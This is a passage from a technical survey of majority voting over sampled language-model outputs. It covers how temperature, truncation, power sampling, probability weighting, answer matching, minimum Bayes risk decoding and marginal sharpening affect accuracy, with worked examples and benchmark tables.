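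Voting over greedy outputs from reordered prompts improved accuracy much less than voting over sampled outputs. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 17.1% with greedy decoding and 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled outputs. A vote over 40 greedy outputs, each from a prompt with the solved examples in a different order, reached 19.2%. Each reordering is a different prompt x and contributes only one greedy path, so the vote shares do not estimate the answer marginal for any single prompt.

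Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found that adding different roles, instructions or ideas to the prompt helped when a question counted as solved if any output was correct, but that the benefit disappeared under majority voting. A single correct output is enough for the first measure, but majority voting improves only if the correct answer overtakes the most common wrong one.

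### Gains on newer models

Wu and colleagues found smaller but substantial gains on open models from 2023 and 2024. Switching from greedy decoding to self-consistency with 32 samples raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.7% on GSM8K, and from 28.6% to 36.1% on the harder MATH500. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 79.0% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 29.6% to 35.4% on MATH500.

Stronger models have since left little room for improvement on these tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one output, so no method could have gained more than two points. It scored 99.2% with three outputs and 99.6% with 15. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points with 20 outputs, or one question out of the 250 tested.

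Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to noise from the extra outputs, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model's judgement may have caused the decline.

Althoubi used a plain count on MATH-500 with Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models, and compared one sample with eight. Voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which scored about 95% to 96% with one sample, and by 3.5 points for the others, which scored 84% to 90%. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and Althoubi calculates that voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the smaller gain may not mean that voting works less well for reasoning models. On four other benchmarks, two of competition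 mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

The gain can also be small on hard questions. In Bahuguna's experiment on GPQA Diamond, 64 votes raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Both are small models without special training for reasoning, and random guessing would score 25%. Bahuguna used 47 of the 198 questions to form hypotheses and the other 151 to test them. On those 151, Llama-3-8B gained about five points, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.8% with either one sample or 64.

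## How temperature and vote weights change what is estimated

Vote shares estimate the answer marginals of the distribution the program samples from, which in practice is rarely the model's own. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* sampled PaLM and GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7, and UL2 and LaMDA at 0.5. For every model except GPT-3, it also sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens. Its vote shares therefore estimated the marginals of altered distributions. Following Qwen's advice to use a temperature of 0.6 has the same effect.

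### The tempered marginal

Let Z be the sum that the program divides by at each step to rescale the tempered probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of a whole output is then

p_T(e, a | x) = p(e, a | x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Summing this over all explanations gives the tempered marginal of answer a. With enough samples, the vote converges to the answer with the largest tempered marginal. The table shows the results for the small model, including two kinds of truncation.

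| Setting | A | B | C | Eventual winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 | B |
| T = 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 | B |
| T = 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | B |
| T = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | B |
| T = 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.16 | A |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 | C |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | C |

A wins below a temperature of about 0.41. Low temperatures shift the vote towards the greedy path, U then U1, because the program sharpens each token separately and B's probability after U is split between U2 and U3. U1 is 1.33 times as probable as U2 at T = 1 and 3.2 times as probable at T = 0.25. If U2 and U3 were two wordings of the same step, B would lose only because that step's probability was split between two phrasings.

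Even a moderate temperature has a large effect over a long text. In the earlier 98-to-2 example, a temperature of 0.7 changes the two probabilities to 99.6% and 0.4%. Over 600 tokens, the entropy falls from nearly 60 nats to about 15, which leaves a few million typical explanations instead of roughly 10²⁶.

High temperatures help B in the small model because they make the possible next steps more equally likely, and B has the most outputs. At T = 2, about 140 samples are enough to reduce C's chance of being ahead to 5%, compared with 1,280 at T = 1. With a real vocabulary, such high temperatures are impractical. Suppose the sensible token has a probability of 98% and the other 2% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. At T = 2, the sensible token's probability drops to 3%.

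Within a moderate range, the choice of sampling settings may matter little for accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* varied T, k and p for PaLM on GSM8K and found that voting was generally robust to these changes. This suggests that the same answer still got the most votes on most of those questions. The vote shares could still have changed a good deal, which matters to anyone who reads them as degrees of confidence.

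When Zhou, Tan and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, voting accuracy fell from 9.40% to 8.73% on AIME problems and from 11.07% to 10.74% on OlympiadBench, but barely changed on MATH (50.57% and 50.66%). They attribute the declines to greater estimation error. However, with 128 samples per question on AIME and OlympiadBench, an answer's vote share has a standard deviation of at most 4.4 percentage points, and the higher temperature also changed the marginals that the votes were estimating. Comparing accuracies at a fixed number of samples cannot separate the effect of estimation error from the effect of the changed marginals.

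### Discarding unlikely tokens

Truncation can change the winner even at T = 1. With k = 2, the program must discard either U2 or U3, so B loses one of its two main routes. With p = 0.8, V1 alone reaches the threshold after V, so the program discards V2 and gives its probability to V1. This moves only 0.04 from B to C, but B led by the same amount.

Truncation gives the discarded probability to the tokens that remain at the same step, so it stays within the same branch. An alternative is to exclude every output that contains a forbidden token and rescale all the remaining outputs together. In the small model with p = 0.8, this would leave B and C tied at 0.375. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using the Pythia language models in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. Rescaling whole outputs preserves the model's relative probabilities, but it produced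 worse text in most configurations. They concluded that the distortion introduced by ordinary truncation is an important part of why it works. Their experiments concerned text generation, so they do not show which approach gives better votes.

A program with access to the token probabilities could sample at a low temperature and correct for it with importance weights, p / p_T. In the small model at T = 0.25, a vote for A would count as 0.47 and a vote for C as 2.2. V2 would come up about once in 40,000 samples, and its vote would count as almost 1,600. These ratios multiply over hundreds of tokens, so the estimate would depend on a few rare outputs. Weighting cannot correct for truncation, because the program never samples the explanations that truncation removes.

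### Raising whole outputs to a power

Power sampling sharpens the distribution in a different way. It raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales once, so that all outputs together add up to 1. With α = 2, the small model's outputs have these weights:

- A: 0.24² = 0.058
- B: 0.18² + 0.18² + 0.04² = 0.066
- C: 0.36² = 0.130

Dividing by their total, 0.254, gives 0.23 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.51 for C. A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but B remains the highest at 0.37.

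*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods generally differ, because temperature sampling divides at each step by a Z that depends on the text so far. In the small model at T = 0.5, Z is 0.52 at the first step, 0.34 after U and 0.82 after V. The weight of an output that starts with V is therefore divided by 0.43, and that of one that starts with U by 0.18. Z is larger where the model is more certain of its next step, so under temperature sampling a very probable continuation after V does not make V itself more likely.

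Power sampling does give V this credit. Its weight for each first step includes everything that could follow:

- U: 0.6² × (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.122
- V: 0.4² × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.131

Power sampling therefore starts with V 52% of the time, whereas a temperature of 0.5 reduces V's share to 31%. Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, in general, power sampling favours tokens with a few very probable continuations, while low temperatures favour tokens with many improbable ones. They consider power sampling's preference valuable for reasoning because one bad choice at a critical point can ruin a solution, and power sampling weights each token partly by what can follow it.

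Computing the exact next-token probabilities requires another intractable sum, over all possible completions, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out. Karan and Du instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, extending the text in stages and making a limited number of random updates at each stage. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples tokens from a proposal distribution and uses an importance weight at every step to correct for its difference from the target distribution.

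In the limit, the methods give different answers. As T approaches 0, ordinary sampling approaches the greedy path, which gives A. As α grows, power sampling approaches the joint mode, which gives C. Only raising the answer marginals to a growing power, as Arzhantsev and colleagues propose, leads to B. Power sampling can lower an answer's share when its support is spread over many explanations, as happens with B.

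### Why weighting votes by probability backfired

Votes can be weighted so that an output counts for more when the model assigns it a higher probability. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* tested two such weights with PaLM. One was the raw probability of the whole output, and the other was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which normalises for length. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

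| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Plain vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Sum of length-normalised weights | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Average of length-normalised weights | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 | 52.1 |
| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |

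Length-normalised weights made almost no difference, but summing raw probabilities removed most of the gain from voting on GSM8K and did worse than greedy decoding on the other three tasks.

One reason is double counting. Samples already arrive in proportion to their probability, so an output that is twice as probable turns up twice as often. If each appearance also counts twice as much, that output has four times the influence. At T = 1, the expected weight that one sample adds to answer a is

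Σₑ p(e, a | x) × p(e, a | x) = Σₑ p(e, a | x)²

These are the same sums of squares as in power sampling with α = 2, so the weighted vote in the small model converges on C, with 51% of the total weight. The experiment sampled at T = 0.7, where the small model would still give C 48%. The correct weight, given by importance sampling, is the model's probability of the output divided by the probability of drawing it. At T = 1 the two probabilities are equal, so every vote has weight 1, as in the plain vote.

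Long outputs make the problem worse. If two 600-token outputs have typical token probabilities of 98% and 97%, their raw probabilities differ by a factor of about 470, so one output can decide the whole vote. The method then behaves much like sample-and-rank, described earlier. Raw probabilities also favour short explanations. With a typical token probability of 98%, a 60-token explanation has 3.4 times the weight of a 120-token one, even if it is shorter because it skips a necessary step. The table does not separate the drop due to length from the drop due to double counting.

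According to the paper, the length-normalised weights made little difference because they were very close to each other, meaning that the model rated the outputs as "similarly likely". In the example above, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.97. The paper adds that the model is therefore poorly calibrated and cannot distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions. The close weights explain why 74.1 and 74.4 are similar, while double counting and length help to explain the 59.9.

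Dividing an answer's total weight by its number of votes removes the effect of how often it occurs. An answer that came up once in 40 samples could then beat one that came up 30 times if its only explanation had slightly more predictable wording. With length-normalised weights, this averaging reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 74.1% to 22.1%, which confirms that most of the useful information is in the vote counts.

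### Counting each distinct output once

The program avoids double counting if it adds each distinct output's probability only once, as in Perplexity Consistency, the method of Zhou, Tan and colleagues described earlier.

The benefit depends on seeing the same outputs again. With n samples, the expected total for an answer is

Σₑ p(e, a | x) × [1 − (1 − p(e, a | x))ⁿ]

where the part in square brackets is the probability that the output appears at least once. In the small model, B's expected total overtakes C's at the fifteenth sample. But when every output is so improbable that none is likely to repeat, the part in brackets is close to n × p(e, a | x), and the expected total is n times the sum of squares. If all the samples are different, Perplexity Consistency gives exactly the same result as a vote weighted by raw probability.

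Zhou, Tan and colleagues assume in their proof that all samples are different, and call this reasonable in practice. As noted earlier, the error in their theorem shrinks like (1 − m/k)ⁿ, which is very slow when k, the number of explanations for the answer, is very large. If an answer has a marginal of 0.4 spread evenly over 10²⁶ explanations, their method covers a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of that marginal after 128 samples, and would need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ samples to cover half of it. A plain vote with 128 samples estimates the same marginal with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points.

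They acknowledge that convergence can degrade from exponential to linear, but describe this as a problem for answers with very small marginal probabilities. The formula shows that it can also happen for a common answer if its probability is spread over enough explanations.

Poor coverage can change the ranking of answers because it does not affect them all equally. The method favours answers whose explanations have less varied wording. If an answer has marginal probability m and k equally probable explanations that rarely repeat, its expected total is proportional to m²/k. An answer with a marginal of 0.6 and 10²⁶ explanations would then rank below one with a marginal of 0.2 and 10²⁵.

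In the experiments, Perplexity Consistency did about as well as voting and showed no drop comparable to PaLM's on GSM8K. The type of probability used may be part of the reason. The formula uses the raw probability of an output, but the paper elsewhere describes perplexity-based confidence as a geometric mean, which is close to equal weighting. If the experiments used the geometric mean, their results provide little evidence about the theorem.

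The full method, RPC, first discards improbable outputs. For each question, it fits two overlapping Weibull distributions to the probabilities of the sampled outputs, one for a high group and one for a low. It then removes outputs that more likely belong to the low group, unless their probability is above average. The table shows the best accuracy that voting reached with InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B and the number of samples RPC needed to match or exceed it.

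| Benchmark | Voting | Samples | RPC | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 50.57% | 64 | 51.16% | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 28.32% | 112 | 29.31% | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.07% | 128 | 11.07% | 64 |
| AIME (1983–2024) | 9.40% | 128 | 9.50% | 48 |

RPC therefore needed at most half as many samples. With equal numbers of samples, it averaged 26.11% over the four benchmarks, against 24.82% for voting, and most of that gain came from MathOdyssey. Faster convergence to the marginals is an unlikely explanation, because Perplexity Consistency alone saved no samples on two of the four benchmarks. Discarding improbable outputs helps if they are more often wrong, and Zhou, Tan and colleagues also suggest that discarding them can reduce model error.

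They repeated the comparison on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 16 samples. RPC scored 76.47% on the AIME problems and voting scored 70.40%, but the difference on MATH was under one point. Here they calculated probabilities only for the text after the model's thinking, so the weights measured how predictable the final response was once the thinking had ended. The result therefore does not test the theorem about summing over explanations.

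### Dividing by length

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to questions about images in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*. They train one model to write explanations and use another to answer from them. Their method, BiN, samples N pairs of explanation and answer, divides the joint probability of each pair by the number of tokens, and returns the answer with the highest estimated marginal.

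As written, the formula divides the probability by the length, which is a much weaker correction than taking a geometric mean. For a 600-token output, it lowers the log-probability by only 6.4 nats, when the log-probability might be −60. The formula also counts each explanation's probability twice if the explanations come from a distribution close to the answering model's own. An unbiased estimate would divide by the probability the first model gave the explanation.

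BiN nevertheless did much better than choosing the single answer with the highest length-normalised log-likelihood. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy on MathVerse was 39.7% against 26.5%, and on MathVista 68.4% against 62.2%. Adding BiN with five samples to two models that had only ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 0.2 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks. These comparisons support combining several outputs, but they do not show that the weights helped, because the baselines did not include a plain vote. In the PaLM experiment, simple counting was at least as good as weighted voting on three of the four tasks and 0.2 points behind on SVAMP.

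### Scoring the explanations

The weights in EASE, the method of Yu and colleagues, come from a judgement about each explanation. After sampling nine explanations at a temperature of 0.7, the program asks the same model whether each one could help to answer the question, and uses the probability of "yes" as its weight ω. It also replaces each sampled answer with the probabilities of all the possible answers:

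score for a = Σᵢ ω(eᵢ) × p(a | x, eᵢ)

Without ω, this is the averaging method described earlier. With ω, explanations with higher model scores count for more, which changes the quantity being estimated. In the small model at T = 1, C would win if its explanation scored more than 11% higher than the average for B's explanations. That would be an improvement if the scores reflected which explanations are correct.

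Yu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on seven language inference and question answering datasets. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vote | 69.21 | 82.19 | 49.77 |
| Explanation scores only | 70.73 | 83.18 | 49.91 |
| Answer probabilities only | 71.37 | 83.79 | 52.81 |
| Both (EASE) | 71.92 | 84.40 | 53.28 |

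Answer probabilities contributed more than explanation scores on all three models. In these experiments, 10% to 15% of the sampled answers were not the most probable answer given their own explanation, so using probabilities could remove some sampling noise. For PaLM 2-S on e-SNLI, the figure was 14.6%, and using answer probabilities raised accuracy from 68.68% to 73.84%. The gain would probably be much smaller for a model like Bahuguna's Qwen2.5-7B, whose explanations almost completely determined the answer.

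The explanation scores depended on good examples. Yu and colleagues showed the model human-written explanations as positive examples, and its own explanations that had led to wrong answers as negative ones. With these examples, scoring alone reached 69.82% on e-SNLI with PaLM 2-S. Without examples, it reached 66.84%, worse than the plain vote.

Both parts require extra computation and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Averaging answer probabilities also requires a short list of possible answers, so for arithmetic Yu and colleagues used only the explanation scores. With Llama 2 7B, these scores raised accuracy from 22.50% to 24.25% on GSM8K and from 54.33% to 56.33% on SVAMP.

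## Answers that cannot be matched word for word

A vote needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Suppose ten outputs answer a question whose correct answer is one half. Two end in "1/2", two in "0.5", one in "one half" and three in "1/3", and two contain no answer that the program counting the votes can read. If the program compares answers character by character, 1/3 wins with three votes, although five of the eight readable outputs are correct. If it treats the three ways of writing one half as the same answer, one half wins by five votes to three.

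Suppose one of the unreadable outputs contained "1/2" in a sentence the program failed to parse. Counting that vote, the character-by-character comparison gives a tie between "1/2" and "1/3", so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) scores ties as a random draw among the tied answers. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, take the tied answer that appeared first. For independent samples the two rules are equally fair, because every order of the outputs is equally likely. A rule that took the smaller number would not be fair, because it would return 1/3 every time.

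Drawing more samples does not fix a vote split between different ways of writing the same answer, because the vote shares estimate the marginals of strings instead of answers. Suppose that in the small model the output through U3 gives answer B as "0.5" and the other two give it as "1/2". B's marginal of 0.40 then splits into 0.18 and 0.22, and the vote converges to C, which has 0.36.

*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) shows an extreme case, in which Gemma 2 9B answered a graduate-level physics question ten times. Six answers gave the correct frequency, γB, but some of them added remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check", and no two of the ten strings matched. The vote was therefore a ten-way tie, and the tie-break picked a wrong answer. Choosing one of the ten at random would have been right 60% of the time, no better than a single sample.

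### Reading and comparing answers

Most programs extract the answer, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the others by fixed rules. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which a symbolic checker can recognise as equal. Rules still miss many matches. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a checker may reject because a space is missing or because one answer has "+∞" and the other "∞".

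In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. The checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and more for stronger models. An error of this size would often be harmless in a vote, since an answer with 60% of the samples would keep about 52%. It matters more when the lead is small or when most of the missed matches fall on one question.

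Faulty checking has distorted published scores too. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (February 2025) announced new evaluations of all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard, using a better answer checker, Math-Verify. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

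A language model can also compare answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a model to treat "0.75", "3/4", "75%" and "three quarters" as one answer before counting. Huang and colleagues used a model only on answers that the rules had rejected, which raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%. The model should also be given the question, because 0.75 and 75% are the same probability, but 0.75 is wrong if the question asks for a percentage.

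Loosening the comparison creates other problems. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a formal checker that rejects 0.4667 as equal to 7/15 because they differ slightly. A tolerance of 0.01 would accept it, but would also match 0.500 with 0.508 and 0.508 with 0.516 while keeping 0.500 and 0.516 apart, so the groups would depend on the order of the comparisons. Extraction can also fail before the comparison. Two of that checker's four errors on 300 examples occurred because a tool extracted an intermediate result instead of the answer.

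### Code, proofs and questions with several right answers

Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, but a computer can run sampled programs on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs. It then selects an answer from the largest group. This assumes that the inputs are varied enough to expose differences, and that running untested code is safe.

If a task supplies examples with known outputs, a system can test candidate programs on them directly. Moghe and Chin (2026) did this in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, using puzzles that each include a few solved examples. Choosing the programs that best reproduced those examples achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the same candidates would have.

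Counting conclusions is useless for proofs, because every attempt to prove a theorem ends in the same statement, so each proof has to be checked separately. A proof checker can do this for proofs in a formal language, but another model often checks those written in ordinary mathematical prose. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes cases where such models rejected valid proofs. One model rejected a proof because it left out a routine derivation. Another rejected a proof that built a standard family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

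Some questions have several different correct answers. In causal analysis, for example, a researcher estimating the effect of one thing on another may be able to adjust for any of several sets of variables. Vaidya and colleagues show that if four valid answers share a probability of 0.6 equally, each has 0.15, and a single invalid answer with 0.4 wins the vote. Merging equivalent answers would not help, because the four valid answers differ in meaning.

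In their experiments on such questions, an invalid answer had the most votes in 39% of 576 sets of up to eight outputs that each contained at least one valid answer. For a version of Qwen 7B trained on the required output format, voting scored 28.9%, choosing the set of variables that overlapped most with the others scored 31.6%, and checking each answer against the rules of causal inference scored 43.8%. The check applied the same rule as the final marking, so its score shows what a nearly ideal check can achieve. In a different test, the model had to work out the causal relations from a written description, and answers were marked using the true relations, which were not available to the check. Checking still scored 14 to 24 points higher than voting.

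### The most central output

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the answer with the highest expected score, does not need exact matches. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the usual steps: sample n outputs, compute the similarity of each pair, and return the output with the highest average similarity to the samples.

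chosen output = the a that maximises (1/n) × Σᵢ G(a, aᵢ)

If G is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the average is a's vote share, and the rule becomes the majority vote. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove this in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the same way.

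Other choices of G let similar answers support each other. The table compares six answers to a question about the capital of France. Word overlap is the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Output | Average with exact matching | Average with word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| It's Paris | 0.17 | 0.36 |
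| Paris, France | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| In Paris | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Lyon (twice) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Exact matching returns Lyon, while word overlap returns Paris. But word overlap would count "Not Paris" as support for "Paris" just as much as "It's Paris". Bertsch and colleagues cite a finding that using COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, led to more errors in names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to them. A measure with that weakness would be a poor choice for mathematics.

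Like voting, minimum Bayes risk decoding assumes that the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one, as *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) points out. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain assumptions its result approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of sampled outputs. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of n, from 780 pairs for 40 outputs to almost half a million for 1,000. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) calls this a serious bottleneck.

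Nguyen and colleagues turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, average the vectors, and return the answer closest to the average, which avoids comparing pairs of answers. With ten samples from Llama 3.2 3B, this scored 80.5% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% for voting. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 65.8% and voting scored 52.8%, but greedy decoding reached 65.0%. GSM8K answers are single numbers, and the experiment kept empty and degenerate outputs, so much of the 13-point gap between the method and voting may come from poor answer extraction. The method can fail when wrong answers lie close together.

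A program can sometimes build a better answer than any it has sampled. Tomov and colleagues treat an answer with several parts as a set, and keep each item that appears in at least half of the samples. Suppose three outputs list the oceans bordering the United States as Atlantic and Pacific, Atlantic and Arctic, and Pacific and Arctic. Each ocean appears in two of the three outputs, so the combined answer correctly lists all three oceans. For longer prose, *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) proposes combining the segments that several samples agree on.

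### Asking a model to choose

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced both the extraction rule and the similarity measure with a prompt. They put all the sampled outputs into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for ordinary voting and 85.7% for greedy decoding. On database queries written by gpt-3.5-turbo, it scored 45.5% without running the queries, almost the same as the 45.6% from running them and grouping them by result. On TruthfulQA, whose free-form answers rule out an ordinary vote, it raised the share of PaLM 2-L's answers judged truthful from 62.1% to 67.7%.

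The method assumes that a model can recognise agreement more reliably than it can recognise a correct answer. The model also has to read every output and, in effect, count how many agree. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from eight samples to 16, which they attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. Asking for the most detailed summary gave better scores than asking for the most consistent one, so part of the benefit can come from a preference unrelated to agreement.

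In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten samples per question and checked how often the model's choice belonged to the largest group of agreeing outputs. The table gives their results on MATH as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, vote | Accuracy, model's choice | Model chose from largest group | Random choice from largest group |
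| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 44.8 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.7 | 75.6 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 | 68.2 | 91.1 | 83.7 |

The smallest Llama model found the majority only slightly more often than chance and lost most of the benefit of voting, while the larger one lost very little. The extra step added 7% to 18% to the running time. Oh and Lee's alternative trains a few special tokens to summarise each output as a vector, so that outputs with the same answer get similar vectors. It added less than 1% to the running time and scored 52.6% on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as voting.

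Counting is therefore the safer choice when answers are easy to compare. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) counts readable answers when a task has a fixed set of options, and uses a model to choose an answer only when the task is free-form.

### Marginal sharpening

In May 2026, Arzhantsev and colleagues proposed a method that neither compares finished answers nor selects one of them. Marginal sharpening raises the answer marginals to a power K and rescales them:

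target for a = m(a | x)ᴷ / Σ_b m(b | x)ᴷ

where b runs over all possible answers. Power sampling raises the probabilities of whole outputs instead, which at a power of 2 made C the favourite in the small model. Marginal sharpening adds up the explanations before it applies the power, so B stays ahead.

| K | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
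| 8 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

For K = 2, the squares are 0.0576, 0.16 and 0.1296, and dividing them by their sum, 0.3472, gives the second row. As K grows, the target probability of the marginal mode approaches 1.

When K is a whole number, the power can be written as an average over K independent explanations:

m(a | x)ᴷ = [Σₑ p(e | x) × p(a | x, e)]ᴷ = average of p(a | x, e₁) × … × p(a | x, e_K)

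The last step holds because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. In the small model, with the first step as the explanation and K = 2, the products are as follows.

| Explanations | Probability | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U and U | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| U and V, in either order | 0.48 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| V and V | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
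| Weighted average | | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.130 |

The last row contains the squared marginals, which are the probabilities that two independent runs both return A, both return B, or both return C. One could therefore sample from the target by running the model K times and keeping the answer only if all K runs agree. The small model's runs would agree 35% of the time for K = 2, but only about twice in ten trillion attempts for K = 32. If the answers were long programs, the runs would hardly ever agree.

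Arzhantsev and colleagues instead write one new answer, token by token:

1. Sample K × S explanations, stopping each one where the answer would begin, and divide them into S groups of K.
2. For each possible next token v of the answer, multiply the probabilities that the K explanations in a group give it.
3. Add these products over the groups, giving more weight to groups that made the answer so far more probable.
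4. Rescale the totals to sum to 1, sample a token, append it to the shared answer and repeat.

As a formula, the probability of v is proportional to

Σₛ wₛ × p(v | x, e₁ˢ, answer so far) × … × p(v | x, e_Kˢ, answer so far)

where wₛ is the weight of group s. A token has a good chance only if several explanations support it.

The exact calculation would include one more factor for each token and group, which measures how well the group's explanations agree on everything that could follow the token. Computing this factor requires a sum over all possible continuations, so the decoder treats it as the same for every token and group, and the factor cancels. The decoder may therefore choose a token that all the explanations support even if they disagree about what comes next.

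Using few groups causes a separate error. With K = 2 and one group, the decoder rescales the products within the pair of explanations it has drawn. A mixed pair always gives B, so over many runs the small model would return B 73% of the time instead of 46%. Using more groups brings the rate closer to 46%.

If explanations almost determine their answers, as Bahuguna found for Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying probabilities works much like voting. Suppose 20 of 32 explanations lead to the answer 20 and 12 lead to the answer 21, and each gives the other answer a log probability of −20. In a single group, the log probabilities sum to about −240 for the answer 20 and −400 for the answer 21. The answer with more explanations wins, unless the explanations for the other answer determine it much more strongly.

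The experiments used Qwen3 models with a limit of 8,192 tokens per output. Voting and marginal sharpening both used 32 samples, and the last column is for K = 4 and S = 8. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Model | One sample | Majority vote | Marginal sharpening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 1.7B | 80.6 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| | 4B | 70.9 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| | 8B | 84.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
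| HumanEval+ (Python functions) | 1.7B | 72.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| | 4B | 84.3 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| | 8B | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1.7B | 22.7 | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| | 4B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| | 8B | 29.6 | 30.9 | 34.9 |

Majority voting did best on MATH-500 with all three models, because a symbolic checker could match most equivalent answers. Its lead was larger when the token limit was tight. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 60.2% with voting and 52.8% with marginal sharpening. On code, marginal sharpening did better than voting, although some of the differences on HumanEval+ are a single problem out of 164. The vote on code compared program text. Grouping programs by their output would be a stronger test, but the experiments did not include it.

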